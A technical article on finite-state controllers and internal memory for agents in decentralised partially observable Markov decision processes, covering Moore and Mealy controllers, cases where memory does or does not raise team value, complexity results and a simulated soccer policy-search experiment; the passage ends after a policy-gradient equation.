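# Finite-state controllers and internal memory for decentralised agents: when adding memory helps and when it does not

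## Agents with partial views and the controllers that give them memory

A decentralised team is a group of agents that share one goal, where each agent has only a partial view of the situation and chooses its own actions. Examples include robots working in different parts of a building and stations sharing a network channel. The designer of such a team must decide what each agent carries over from one moment to the next. An agent can react only to its current observation, or it can have an internal state, a small memory that observations change and that helps determine the next action. Adding internal state multiplies the settings that a planner or learning algorithm must get right, so a designer would like to know in advance whether it will improve the team's performance.

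### A team of two robots

Researchers usually model such teams as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. In a small example from *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2012), two robots collect cans in an office building. On each step, a robot can search for a small can, search for a large can, or recharge its battery. A small can earns the team 2 points. A large can earns 5, but only if both robots go for it on the same step. Searching for a large can also drains the battery faster. Each robot can read its own battery level, high or low, but not its partner's.

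The team earns 4 if both robots hunt small cans, 5 if both hunt the large one, and 2 if they split. A robot with a charged battery therefore has to guess what its partner is about to do.

Formally, a Dec-POMDP has these parts:

- a set of agents $I$, here the two robots;
- a set of states $S$, with a probability distribution $b_0$ over the starting state. The robots have four states, one for each combination of battery levels;
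- a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$. One action from every agent makes a joint action $a$, so three actions each give nine joint actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$, one number for the whole team;
- a set of observations $\Omega_i$ for each agent, here "high" and "low", with probabilities $P(o \mid s', a)$ for each joint observation $o$;
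- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The robots have $\gamma = 0.9$, so a point earned ten steps ahead counts for about a third of a point now.

On every step all agents act at once, the state changes, the team collects its reward and each agent receives its own observation. The algorithm that designs or trains the agents uses the reward, but the agents do not use it when they choose actions. The aim is to find a set of policies, one for each agent, with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. In the can problem the two battery readings together would reveal the state exactly, but no robot has both.

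An agent's local history is everything it has done and observed so far. As Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a policy in the most general case maps local histories to actions. A reactive, or memoryless, policy picks the action from the current observation alone. A stochastic policy picks among actions at random with set probabilities. For example, an agent with a high battery might choose the large can with probability 0.7 and a small one otherwise.

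When agents can use their whole histories, some deterministic set of policies is always among the best, so randomness adds nothing. Randomness can help when memory is limited, because an agent that has lost track of its past may keep repeating a low-reward loop, and a random choice can get it out.

With a longer history, a can robot could partly infer its partner's battery level. Suppose both robots start fully charged and each follows a rule that the designer knows. The chance that the partner still has a high battery then depends on how many steps have passed. A robot that counts steps can follow a plan that takes this into account, but a reactive robot cannot count them.

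### Compressing the history

The number of observation histories an agent can meet grows exponentially with the length of the task. Over $H$ steps it is $(|\Omega_i|^H - 1)/(|\Omega_i| - 1)$, where $|\Omega_i|$ is the number of possible observations. A can robot can meet 1,023 histories in ten steps, and a deterministic policy assigns one of three actions to each. Each robot therefore has $3^{1023}$ possible policies, a number with 489 digits, compared with nine deterministic reactive policies. A team that runs indefinitely would need an infinite table. In *My Brain is Full*, Lusena, Li and colleagues (2013) gave this growth as the reason nobody can store such policies as tables, even for a single agent.

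In a POMDP, the single-agent version of the model, the agent can replace its history with a belief state, a probability distribution over the states of the world that it updates by Bayes' rule after each step. This belief keeps everything in the history that is relevant to future reward. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) point out in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* that a finite memory generally cannot hold beliefs exactly, because they vary continuously. A belief state is not enough for a team member, because its best action also depends on what its teammates have observed and will do. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2009) note in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that an agent generally cannot estimate this from its own observations.

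A finite-state controller is a cruder summary of the past that any agent can carry. It has a fixed number of internal states, called nodes to keep them apart from the states of the world. One rule picks the action and another picks the next node. Here is a two-node controller for a can robot:

| Current node | Battery reads high | Battery reads low |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | search for the large can, stay in node 1 | recharge, go to node 2 |
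| Node 2 | search for a small can, go to node 1 | recharge, stay in node 2 |

Suppose the robot starts in node 1 and its next four readings are high, low, high, high.

1. The first reading is high, so the robot searches for the large can and stays in node 1.
2. The battery then reads low. The robot recharges and moves to node 2.
3. The battery reads high again, but from node 2 this leads to a small can and a return to node 1.
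4. On the last high reading the robot goes back to the large can.

The robot responded to "high" in two different ways, which no deterministic reactive policy can do. Node 2 records only that the previous reading was low. After the fourth reading the robot is in node 1, where four high readings would also have left it, so the controller has no record of the trip to the charger.

This controller uses its memory as a sliding window over the latest readings. Nodes can also count steps, or retain one early cue through any number of irrelevant observations. Lusena and colleagues limited only the number of nodes and let the search algorithm determine how they were used.

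Even a large controller may fall short of the best policy. Hansen (1998) noted in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* that a single agent's optimal policy is sometimes equivalent to a finite-state controller, and that otherwise a controller can come arbitrarily close to it. Bernstein and colleagues point out that an optimal team policy may also need infinitely many nodes, but that a finite number is enough to come within any chosen margin of it.

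### Moore and Mealy controllers

The controller in the table is a Mealy controller, so its action depends on both the node and the current observation. In a Moore controller, the action depends only on the node, and the observation affects only which node the controller moves to. A Moore controller needs three nodes to behave like the two-node controller above, one each for the large can, the small can and the charger.

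Mealy and Moore controllers differ most when they have only one node. A one-node Mealy controller can choose a different action for each observation, so it is a reactive policy. A one-node Moore controller takes the same action, or chooses among actions with the same probabilities, at every step, whatever the agent observes. Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein observed in *Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs* (2010) that a Moore controller may need as many nodes as there are observations just to copy a reactive policy. Observations that call for the same action can share a node. A Mealy controller can copy any Moore controller without using more nodes.

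They also computed both kinds of controller for three two-agent problems: meeting in a grid (two possible observations per agent), pushing boxes (five) and running Mars rovers (eight). The values below are averages over ten runs from random starting points. A dash marks a size that the solver could not handle or for which they list no result.

| Nodes | Grid, Mealy | Grid, Moore | Boxes, Mealy | Boxes, Moore | Rovers, Mealy | Rovers, Moore |
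|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 3.58 | 123.46 | −1.58 | 18.92 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 4.83 | 124.20 | 31.97 | 19.17 | 8.16 |
| 3 | 5.87 | 5.23 | 133.67 | 46.28 | 19.67 | – |
| 4 | 6.05 | 5.62 | 143.14 | 50.64 | – | – |
| 5 | 6.13 | 5.66 | – | – | – | – |

The Moore columns overstate the benefit of memory, because much of what extra Moore nodes add is the ability to react to the current observation. In box pushing, the value rises from below zero with one Moore node to about 50 with four, but a one-node Mealy controller, which has no memory, reaches 123. The Mealy columns give a fairer measure of memory. From the smallest Mealy controller to the largest, the value rises by about 16% in box pushing, 11% in the grid and 4% for the rovers.

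The grid columns also show that the solver missed better controllers. With two observations, a three-node Moore controller can copy a one-node Mealy controller by using one node for the opening move and one for each observation. So a three-node Moore controller worth at least 5.50 exists, but the solver's average was 5.23. The Mealy column dips from 6.00 to 5.87 for the same reason, since a larger controller can always imitate a smaller one.

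### The value of a set of controllers

To compare controllers a designer needs to know what a given set of them will earn. Let $q$ stand for the list of nodes that the agents currently occupy, one node $q_i$ per agent. For Moore controllers, the expected discounted reward from nodes $q$ and world state $s$ onwards is

$$V(q,s)=\sum_{a}\prod_{i}P(a_i\mid q_i)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{o}P(o\mid s',a)\sum_{q'}\prod_{i}P(q_i'\mid q_i,a_i,o_i)\,V(q',s')\Big].$$

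$P(a_i \mid q_i)$ is the probability that agent $i$ picks action $a_i$ in its node $q_i$. The product over agents gives the probability of the joint action, and the sum runs over all joint actions. Inside the brackets, $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and the remaining term is the discounted future value. In that term, the world moves to $s'$, the agents receive the joint observation $o$, and each agent moves to a new node $q_i'$ with a probability that depends on its own node, action and observation. $V(q',s')$ is the value from there on.

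The two products make the controllers decentralised. Each factor uses only one agent's information, so no agent's choice can depend on a teammate's node or observation. In a Mealy controller, the action probabilities also depend on the current observation, so the value needs the observation as a third argument.

If the controllers are fixed, this is a set of linear equations, one for each combination of nodes and world state. For two can robots with two nodes each, there are sixteen equations, which a computer solves immediately. The team's value is $V(q^0,s)$ averaged over the starting distribution $b_0$, where $q^0$ is the list of starting nodes.

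Finding the best controllers of a given size is much harder. The probabilities become unknowns that multiply one another, and the problem has many local optima. These are policies that no small change, or no change by one agent alone, can improve, although better ones exist. General-purpose solvers stop at a local optimum with no guarantee that it is the best policy.

### Shared random signals and learned memory

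The products in the value equation also rule out some useful behaviour that needs no information about the world. In an example from *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, one agent picks the drink for a meal and the other picks the food. The ideal is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If the agents draw independently at those rates, 18% of meals are mismatched.

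A correlation device solves this problem. It is a source of random signals that all agents can see and that carries no information about the world, like a coin tossed before each step in view of the whole team. The designer can also draw the random numbers beforehand and give every agent a copy. Bernstein and colleagues constructed a two-agent problem with stakes of size $R$, in which memoryless agents that randomise separately lose at least $R/2$ per step in expectation, while with a shared coin their expected loss is zero.

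The device can partly substitute for memory. Bernstein and colleagues proved that larger controllers without the device can always match the value of smaller ones with it, though how much larger they must be remained an open problem. On the can problem, Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein found that the device raised the value of small controllers but was no longer useful for larger ones.

Most current work on learning teams uses recurrent networks instead of small controllers. A recurrent network is a neural network that passes an internal vector from one step to the next. It is a state machine like a controller, as *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, but its memory is a list of real numbers and so has infinitely many possible values. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) describes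 converting a recurrent network into a controller by adding a layer that maps the internal vector to a finite set of codes, which serve as the controller's nodes.

A feed-forward network keeps no memory between steps, so it is a reactive policy. Experimenters can therefore measure how much memory helps by training one team with recurrent networks and a matched team with feed-forward ones, then subtracting the second team's return (its total reward) from the first's. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) used this difference, the memory gap, to audit common benchmarks.

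### Three reasons why added memory may bring nothing

A memory gap near zero has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different responses from the designer.

The task may not need memory. Kutay and colleagues derived a lower bound on the reward that a single agent must lose when its memory is limited to a given number of bits. The bound depends on how much reward a wrong action loses, how often the agent meets situations where the choice matters, and how uncertain the right action remains given the agent's current observation and memory. If the current observation settles the choice, that uncertainty is zero and memory does not help. This can happen even when much of the state is hidden, because, as Tessera and colleagues note, the hidden part may have no effect on the reward or may duplicate what the agents can already see.

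Alternatively, the task needs memory but the agents have too little of it, or the wrong form. Kutay and colleagues work out a case exactly. An object moves at random around a ring of $K$ positions, and the agent earns 1 point for each step on which it names the right position. With probability $q$ the sensor reports the position itself, and otherwise only how far the object has just moved. If the sensor never fails and the number of nodes $N$ is a power of two that divides $K$, the smallest possible loss is

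$$\frac{\gamma(1-q)}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right).$$

With 16 positions, $q = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, perfect play is worth 10. A one-node controller falls 4.22 short of that, a four-node controller falls 3.38 short, and a sixteen-node controller achieves it. Using four nodes therefore closes only a fifth of the one-node controller's gap, and a designer who stopped there could easily conclude that memory hardly matters in this problem.

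The form of the memory can matter as much as its size. Kutay and colleagues tested two kinds of three-bit memory on a benchmark called shuttle. An agent with a sliding window over recent observations earned nothing, while an agent whose memory they had built to keep the distinctions relevant to its choices earned 32.94, as much as a planner with the full belief state. These are single-agent results, but they apply to a team member whose teammates' controllers stay fixed, because its problem is then an ordinary POMDP.

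Third, the search may fail to find a good use for the memory even though one exists. You, Schutz and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics*, name poor local optima as a common weakness of methods that optimise controllers for teams. Learning algorithms have the same problem. Tessera and colleagues found no significant memory gap in Hanabi, a cooperative card game built around hidden information, which they attributed to training that failed to exploit the recurrent networks. But more memory can make the search easier. Lusena and colleagues' single-agent search algorithms reached optimal value more often when given more nodes than an optimal policy required. The search may therefore work best with more memory than the finished policy needs.

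A null result alone is not enough to determine which of these explanations is correct. In 2000 Peshkin and colleagues found almost no benefit from four-node Moore controllers in simulated soccer. They favoured the first explanation, expecting memory to matter on larger fields with larger teams.

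## What can be proved about when a team member needs memory

For some classes of problem, it is possible to prove whether memory can raise a team's value without training or computing a controller. The simplest case is a team in which every agent sees the whole state. Such a team can act like a single agent that chooses joint actions, and a single agent that sees the state always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and reactive. Each member can work out the same joint action from the current state and perform its own part, so memory cannot raise the team's value.

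This holds for tasks that run indefinitely with discounted rewards. In a task with a deadline, the best action can also depend on how many steps remain, so an agent without a clock may need controller nodes to count steps. For such tasks, *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) defines a policy as a rule that maps the state and the time step to an action.

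### Agents that move and observe independently

Most team members see only part of the state, but the latest observation can still be enough. Goldman and Zilberstein (2004), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, proved this for teams that meet four conditions, given here for two agents:

- The state splits into two local states, $s=(s_1,s_2)$, and each changes independently of the other agent, so that $P(s'\mid s,a)=P_1(s_1'\mid s_1,a_1)\,P_2(s_2'\mid s_2,a_2)$.
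- What an agent observes depends only on its own action and on its own local state before and after that action.
- The two observations together determine the state.
- The team starts from one known state.

The first three conditions imply that each agent knows its own local state with certainty. Agent $i$ then has an optimal policy of the form $\delta_i: S_i\times T\to A_i$, where $S_i$ is its set of local states and $T$ the set of time steps. This holds however the reward depends on the two agents. In Goldman and Zilberstein's example, two robots try to meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each knows its own coordinates but cannot see the other. A robot can choose its best move from its current position and the time, without remembering its route.

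A later proof by Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012), in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, makes the reason clear. On the last step, agent 1 has a history $h_1$ and wants the action

$$\arg\max_{a_1}\sum_{h_2}P(h_2\mid h_1)\,R\big(s,a_1,\sigma_2(h_2)\big),$$

where $h_2$ is a possible history of agent 2 and $\sigma_2(h_2)$ is the action that agent 2 takes after it. Nothing that agent 1 does or sees depends on agent 2, so $P(h_2\mid h_1)=P(h_2)$. Agent 1's history then affects the sum only through its current local state, which is part of $s$. The same argument works for the step before, and so on back to the start. An earlier proof had assumed that the teammates were reactive too. This one holds whatever the teammates do, so in these problems a teammate's memory gives an agent no reason to have memory of its own.

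Without the condition on the start state, an agent can need memory even when the agents move and observe independently and together see the whole state. Suppose both agents start at "left" or both start at "right", with equal chance. Agent 1 then moves to a blank location while agent 2 stays put, and the team earns a point if agent 1 names agent 2's location. A reactive agent 1 is right only half the time, while one that remembers where it started is always right.

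Shared surroundings can have the same effect. If the partner heads for one meeting place in sunshine and another in rain, an agent that remembers the morning's weather knows where its partner went. Goldman and Zilberstein excluded features such as the weather, which both agents can see and neither controls.

### Clocks and records

The theorem also lets each agent base its actions on the current time, which can require unlimited memory in an open-ended task. In *Multiagent Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues (2026) studied teams in which only the first arrival counts, such as cars carrying blood to a hospital by separate routes. They found that an optimal policy may need arbitrarily large memory even though each car moves independently and always knows its own position.

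A junction with two roads to the hospital, like those in the opening example, shows why a driver might need to count steps. One road takes two steps. The other is equally likely to take one step or four, an average of 2.5. If the partner is still ten steps from the hospital, the driver should take the two-step road. If the partner will arrive in exactly two steps, the wait for the first arrival cannot exceed two steps, and the uncertain road reduces its expected length from 2 steps to 1.5. The better road therefore depends on how long the cars have been travelling.

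Some problems satisfy the theorem only because the local state already includes a record of the past. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) describes three rovers that collect data from seven sites. Three of the sites are each within reach of two rovers. One of these shared sites is worth 5 points to each rover that samples it, plus a bonus of 5 if both do. Another is worth 9 points in total, whether one rover samples it or both.

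These rewards tie the rovers' decisions together, but they do not create a need for memory. A rover never learns anything about its partner during the mission, so it can rely on the designer's advance calculation of how likely the partner is to visit a site. A rover does need to know which sites it has already sampled, so Becker and colleagues record this in its local state, using one bit per site, along with its location and the time left. For a reward for repeating an action $x$ times, they likewise add a counter of about $\log_2 x$ bits to the local state.

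The resulting policy is reactive only because the rover can read these bits at every step. A rover that observed only its location and the time would have to store them in its controller's nodes. A designer applying the theorem should therefore check what the agents' real sensors show, since a convenient mathematical description may include information the sensors don't provide.

It is less clear what happens when the conditions fail. Goldman and Zilberstein conjectured that an optimal policy depends on the agent's entire sequence of observations if the agents' observations are linked, or if their combined observations leave part of the state hidden. For example, if some grid cells can hold only one robot at a time, a robot in such a cell learns that its partner is elsewhere, and this may be worth remembering after it moves on.

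### How much a reactive policy can lose

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) describes a problem in which a single reactive agent does as badly as possible in the long run. The world has two states that look identical to the agent. Action A always leads to state 1 and action B to state 2. The agent earns $R$ points when its action changes the state and loses $R$ points when it does not.

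A deterministic reactive agent sees the same thing at every step, so it repeats one action forever. At best, its first action changes the state and every later one loses $R$. An agent that alternates between A and B may lose $R$ on its first step but earns $R$ on every later step. Alternating takes two nodes, or one bit of memory. The table gives the discounted returns, with values for $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$.

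| Policy | Return | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy of an agent that sees the state | $R/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 |
| Alternating A and B, from the worse start | $-R+\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ | 8 |
| Fair coin at every step | 0 | 0 |
| Best deterministic reactive policy, from the better start | $R-\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ | −8 |

For any discount factor, an agent that chooses its actions by flipping a fair coin has a return exactly midway between those of the deterministic reactive agent and the alternating one. An agent using a biased coin does worse on average because it repeats its last action more often.

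Singh and colleagues describe the loss as arbitrarily high because it grows with $R$, though any loss grows when the rewards are scaled up. The long-run averages are more informative. The deterministic reactive agent averages $-R$ per step, the lowest possible average in this problem, while the alternating agent averages $R$, the highest.

Singh and colleagues still recommended searching among stochastic reactive policies, because they thought that searching over policies that change with time could require too much computation. They conceded that this was the only justification for leaving such policies out.

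Bernstein and colleagues used a two-agent version of this problem to show the value of a shared coin. If the problem starts in a known state, two nodes per agent, or one bit of memory each, are enough for the team to alternate in step without the coin. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that the team then earns $R$ on every step, compared with an average of zero for memoryless agents with a shared coin.

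These examples show how large the loss can be, but not that large losses are common. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, reactive policies can perform fairly well in many problems where agents see only part of the state.

### Keeping track of teammates

Unlike a single agent, a team member needs more than a belief about the state, because it must also predict its teammates' actions. In *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin (2015) give two properties that together make a summary of the history sufficient for choosing actions. The agent must be able to update the summary using only its latest action and observation, and the summary must predict each action's expected reward as well as the full history would.

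One example is a team of three agents with noisy sensors that must reach their goal locations as soon as possible. The current observation is easy to update, because each new observation replaces the last. But it predicts the reward less well than the full history, which contains more evidence about whether the team has reached its goal. The probability that the team is at its goal predicts the immediate reward perfectly, but an agent cannot work out the next step's probability from it, because it leaves out where the team is when it is not at the goal.

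A joint belief about the state and all the teammates' histories has both properties, but there are so many possible histories that it soon becomes too large to store.

The problem becomes much smaller if the teammates use finite-state controllers that the agent knows. However long a teammate's history is, its future behaviour depends only on its current node and what it observes from then on. The agent therefore needs a belief only about the state and the teammates' nodes. Suppose agent $i$ has one partner, $j$, with a known Moore controller. After taking action $a_i$ and observing $o_i$, agent $i$ updates its belief $b$ as follows:

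$$b'(s',q_j')\propto\sum_{s,q_j}b(s,q_j)\sum_{a_j}P(a_j\mid q_j)\,P(s'\mid s,a_i,a_j)\sum_{o_j}P(o_i,o_j\mid s',a_i,a_j)\,P(q_j'\mid q_j,a_j,o_j).$$

The probabilities are the same as in the equation for a team's value. Agent $i$ knows its own observation but not its partner's, so it sums over every observation its partner might have made. The symbol $\propto$ means that agent $i$ rescales the results to add up to 1.

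This is the ordinary belief update for a single agent, with the pair $(s,q_j)$ in place of the state. Adding memory to one agent therefore gives the others more to track. The two can-collecting robots have four world states, so if one robot has a single node, the other must track four possibilities. If the first robot has two nodes, the other must track eight, and with ten nodes it must track forty.

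Giving one agent more memory can make its teammates' memory harder to remove. Bernstein and colleagues shrink a controller by deleting a node and redirecting its incoming links to a random mixture of the agent's other nodes. To ensure that this loses no value, the mixture must do at least as well as the deleted node for every combination of world state and teammates' nodes. In the can-robot problem, which has four world states, this means four requirements if the robot's partner has one node and eight if the partner has two.

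However, a larger hidden state does not always make memory useful. When agents move and observe independently from a known start, an agent's observations give it no information about its partner, so its belief about the partner's node depends only on the time.

### A cue that both agents must recall

Memory can also be worthless to one agent until its partner has memory too. Suppose two agents see the same cue, "left" or "right" with equal probability. On the next step both see a blank screen, and each must name the cue. The team scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. The agents' actions on the first step have no effect.

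Two reactive agents see the same blank screen whatever the cue was. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that they answer "left". The team's expected score is

$$\tfrac12\,p_1p_2+\tfrac12\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

The highest value of this expression is 1/2, which the team achieves if both agents always say "left" or both always say "right".

With one bit of memory, agent 1 always names the cue correctly. Agent 2 still cannot tell the two cues apart and is right half the time, whatever its value of $p_2$, so the team's score is still 1/2. If agent 2 also gets a bit, the score rises to 1.

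A shared coin does not help. For each outcome of the coin, two reactive agents answer "left" with some probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. No choice of these scores more than 1/2, so the average over the coin's outcomes cannot exceed 1/2 either. If only one agent has memory, the other is still right only half the time, because the coin is independent of the cue. The coin can stop the agents from contradicting each other, but they can also avoid this by agreeing always to say "left".

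Changing how the team scores makes a large difference. Suppose each correct answer earns the team half a point, whatever the other agent says. Each agent's memory is then useful by itself:

| Agents with a bit of memory | Score if both must be right | Score with separate credit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If each agent earns credit separately, each bit of memory adds 1/4 to the score. If both agents must be right to earn credit, the first bit adds nothing and the second adds 1/2. In that case, an experiment that gave memory to only one agent would find no benefit, even though giving it to both would double the score.

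The same feature can make good controllers harder to find. Suppose both agents have one bit of memory but ignore it and always say "left". No change by one agent can improve the score, so this is a local optimum. Small changes by both agents help very little. If each begins to answer "right" on a tenth of the trials with a right cue, independently of the other, both are correct on only one in a hundred of those trials, and the score rises from 0.5 to 0.505. If each agent were credited separately, the same change would raise the score to 0.55.

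Where the search starts also matters. If both agents begin by answering at random, the team scores 1/4, and one agent can raise this to 1/2 by using its memory. The other can then raise it to 1 by using its own. A learning algorithm therefore has an incentive to use memory from the beginning if it starts from random answers, but not if it has already settled on a fixed answer.

### How large a controller and how hard a search

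Bernstein and colleagues' proof that finite controllers can come within any chosen margin of the best team policy, even one that needs infinitely many nodes, relies on discounting. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, everything a team earns after the first $H$ steps is worth at most

$$\frac{\gamma^H R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A controller that is optimal for the first $H$ steps therefore falls short by at most this amount. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a maximum reward of 5, $H=38$ is enough to keep the shortfall within 1 point. A Moore controller can play optimally for 38 steps if it has a separate node for every observation history the agent can have in that time. With two possible observations, that takes about 275 billion nodes per agent.

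Far smaller controllers may do just as well in a particular problem, but the proof does not identify them. Controllers also grow quickly in the algorithm that Bernstein and colleagues built on the proof. Each round adds a node for every way of choosing an action and then a next node for each observation. For a can robot with three actions and two observations, a controller with $n$ nodes gains $3n^2$ nodes. One node becomes 4, then 52, then 8,164, then about 200 million after the fourth round. The algorithm therefore has to remove nodes between rounds.

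Whether an agent needs its history also affects how hard it is to find the best policy. Computer scientists classify problems by how computing time grows with their size. The table shows the classes that Goldman and Zilberstein list for teams with a deadline.

| What the agents see | What an optimal policy uses | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent sees the whole state | State and time | P-complete |
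| Independent agents see their own local states | Local state and time | NP-complete |
| General case | Whole local history | NEXP-complete |

A computer can solve any problem in P in polynomial time. It can check a proposed solution to a problem in NP in polynomial time, but may need exponential time to check one for a problem in NEXP. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. The general team problem is NEXP-complete even with two agents, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time.

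Much of the difference comes from the number of policies. Over ten steps, an agent with two local states and three actions has $3^{20}$ policies based on local state and time, or about 3.5 billion. If it must use its whole observation history, it has $3^{1023}$. Simple goals can make the search even easier. If two independent robots have one agreed meeting place and every move carries the same penalty, each can take its own best route there, and the problem is in P.

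In the general case, the problem is still hard when an approximate answer is acceptable. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a proof that approximating the best policy for a team with a deadline remains in NEXP. For tasks without a deadline, the exact problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every instance.

Leaving out memory does not make the search easy either. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof that finding the best deterministic reactive policy for one agent is NP-hard. Jonáš and colleagues proved that their delivery problem is NP-hard for two memoryless agents, even though both always know their own positions.

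They also showed that finding the best policies with $m$ memory states per agent is equivalent to finding the best memoryless policies in an enlarged problem, where each agent's memory is part of its local state. Becker and colleagues used the same construction for their rovers. Algorithms for memoryless policies can therefore also be used to find finite-state controllers, though on a larger problem.

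### When memory has a price

All these results assume that memory uses no resources, so adding it can never lower the best achievable value. In real agents, memory takes energy, hardware or training time. In *Theoretical Analysis of Resource-Induced Phase Transitions in Estimation Strategies*, Tottori and Kobayashi (2025) worked out when a single agent should use memory despite these demands.

Their agent estimates a quantity $x_t$ that fluctuates randomly around zero. At each moment it gets a noisy reading of $x_t$, and it also has a memory $z_t$, a single number that it can change at a rate $v_t$. The agent minimises the long-run average of

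$$Q\,(x_t-\hat x_t)^2+M\,v_t^2,$$

where $\hat x_t$ is its estimate. $Q$ sets the cost of errors and $M$ the cost of changing the memory. Three other numbers describe the problem: $D$ is the strength of the fluctuations in $x_t$, $E$ is the variance of the sensor noise, and $F$ is the strength of the noise that corrupts the memory.

Only two ratios turn out to matter. One is $\beta=E/D$, which measures how unreliable the sensor is. The other is $\delta=QD/(MF)$, which is high when errors are expensive and memory is cheap and accurate. Tottori and Kobayashi showed that the optimal agent leaves its memory unused whenever

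$$\frac{2\beta^2\delta}{(1+2\beta)^2(1+4\beta)}<1.$$

If every parameter except $Q$ is 1, this rules out memory for $Q$ below 22.5. Meeting the threshold does not guarantee that memory helps. In the simulations, the agent still did best without memory at $Q=100$ and did best with it at $Q=1000$. As $Q$ rises, a strategy that uses memory first appears as an inferior alternative and then overtakes the memoryless one, so the best strategy jumps abruptly from using no memory to using a substantial amount.

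Memory is worth using only when sensor noise is moderate. With a very good sensor, the current reading is enough, and a very bad sensor's readings contain too little information to be worth storing. Tottori and Kobayashi note that recent experiments found a similar pattern in people. If $\delta$ is 100, the formula rules out memory when $\beta$ is below about 0.1 or above about 11. If $\delta$ is less than about 22, it rules out memory at every level of sensor noise.

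An earlier paper in this line of work, *Resource Limitations induce Phase Transitions in Biological Information Processing* (2024), measured the benefit of memory as the fraction of the total cost that memory removes. This measure resembles the memory gap but already subtracts the agent's memory cost.

These thresholds are for one agent in a problem with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. *Mean-Field Control Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control with Finite-Dimensional Memories* (2022) extends the approach to teams by adding a penalty for each controller's memory to the team's objective. In that model a controller acts on its memory alone, like a Moore controller, so an agent incurs the memory penalty even when it reacts only to its current observation. *Theory for Optimal Estimation and Control under Resource Limitations* (2024) lets the agent also act on its current observation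 directly, like a Mealy controller, which separates the penalty for remembering from the penalty for reacting.

Suppose that in the cue problem the team loses $c > 0$ points for each agent given a bit of memory. If both agents must be right, the team earns 1/2 with no memory, $1/2-c$ with one bit and $1-2c$ with two. Two bits are the best choice when $c$ is below 1/4, but giving a bit to only one agent always lowers the score. With separate credit the threshold is also 1/4, but below it each agent's bit raises the score on its own. A designer who tested memory on one agent at a time would therefore find the best choice with separate credit, but would always reject memory if both agents had to be right.

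## The 2000 soccer experiment in which four-state controllers did not help

In 2000, Peshkin and colleagues gave both players on a simulated soccer team a Moore controller with four nodes. The team did hardly better than it did with reactive policies. Giving memory to only one agent at a time would hide its value in a task like the cue problem, but that cannot explain this result because both players had memory.

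### How the players learned

The players learned by policy search, which adjusts the probabilities in a policy directly. Each player's weights are adjustable numbers that determine how likely it is to take each action and move to each node. When a reward arrives, the player makes the choices that preceded it more likely, or less likely if the reward was negative. On average, these changes follow the gradient of the team's value, the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the value fastest. Peshkin and colleagues call the method distributed gradient descent, although it raises the value.

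If the team receives reward $r(t)$ at step $t$, agent $i$ changes a weight $w_i$ by

$$\Delta w_i=\alpha\,\gamma^t r(t)\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\Big[\ln P\big(q_i(\tau)\mid q_i(\tau-1),o_i(\tau)\big)+\ln P\big(a_i(\tau)\mid q_i(\tau)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $q_i(\tau)$, $o_i(\tau)$ and $a_i(\tau)$ are the agent's node, observation and action at step $\tau$. The first logarithm trains the memory by raising the probability of the node changes that preceded a goal, and the second trains the actions.

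Suppose a reactive player has a 0.2 probability of passing in some situation, and its other five actions are equally likely. Each action's probability is proportional to $e^w$, where $w$ is that action's weight. The player then passes and its team scores immediately. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight for passing rises by $0.05\times(1-0.2)=0.04$, and the probability of passing in that situation rises to about 0.208.

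Nothing in the formula refers to a teammate's weights, observations or actions. Peshkin and colleagues proved that agents learning separately in this way make exactly the same changes as a central learner that adjusts all their weights together (their Theorem 1). The proof requires a factored policy, in which each agent's choices depend only on its own history. The probability of a joint action is then a product with one factor per agent, and taking logarithms turns it into a sum:

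$$\ln \Pr(a\mid h)=\sum_i \ln P(a_i\mid h_i).$$

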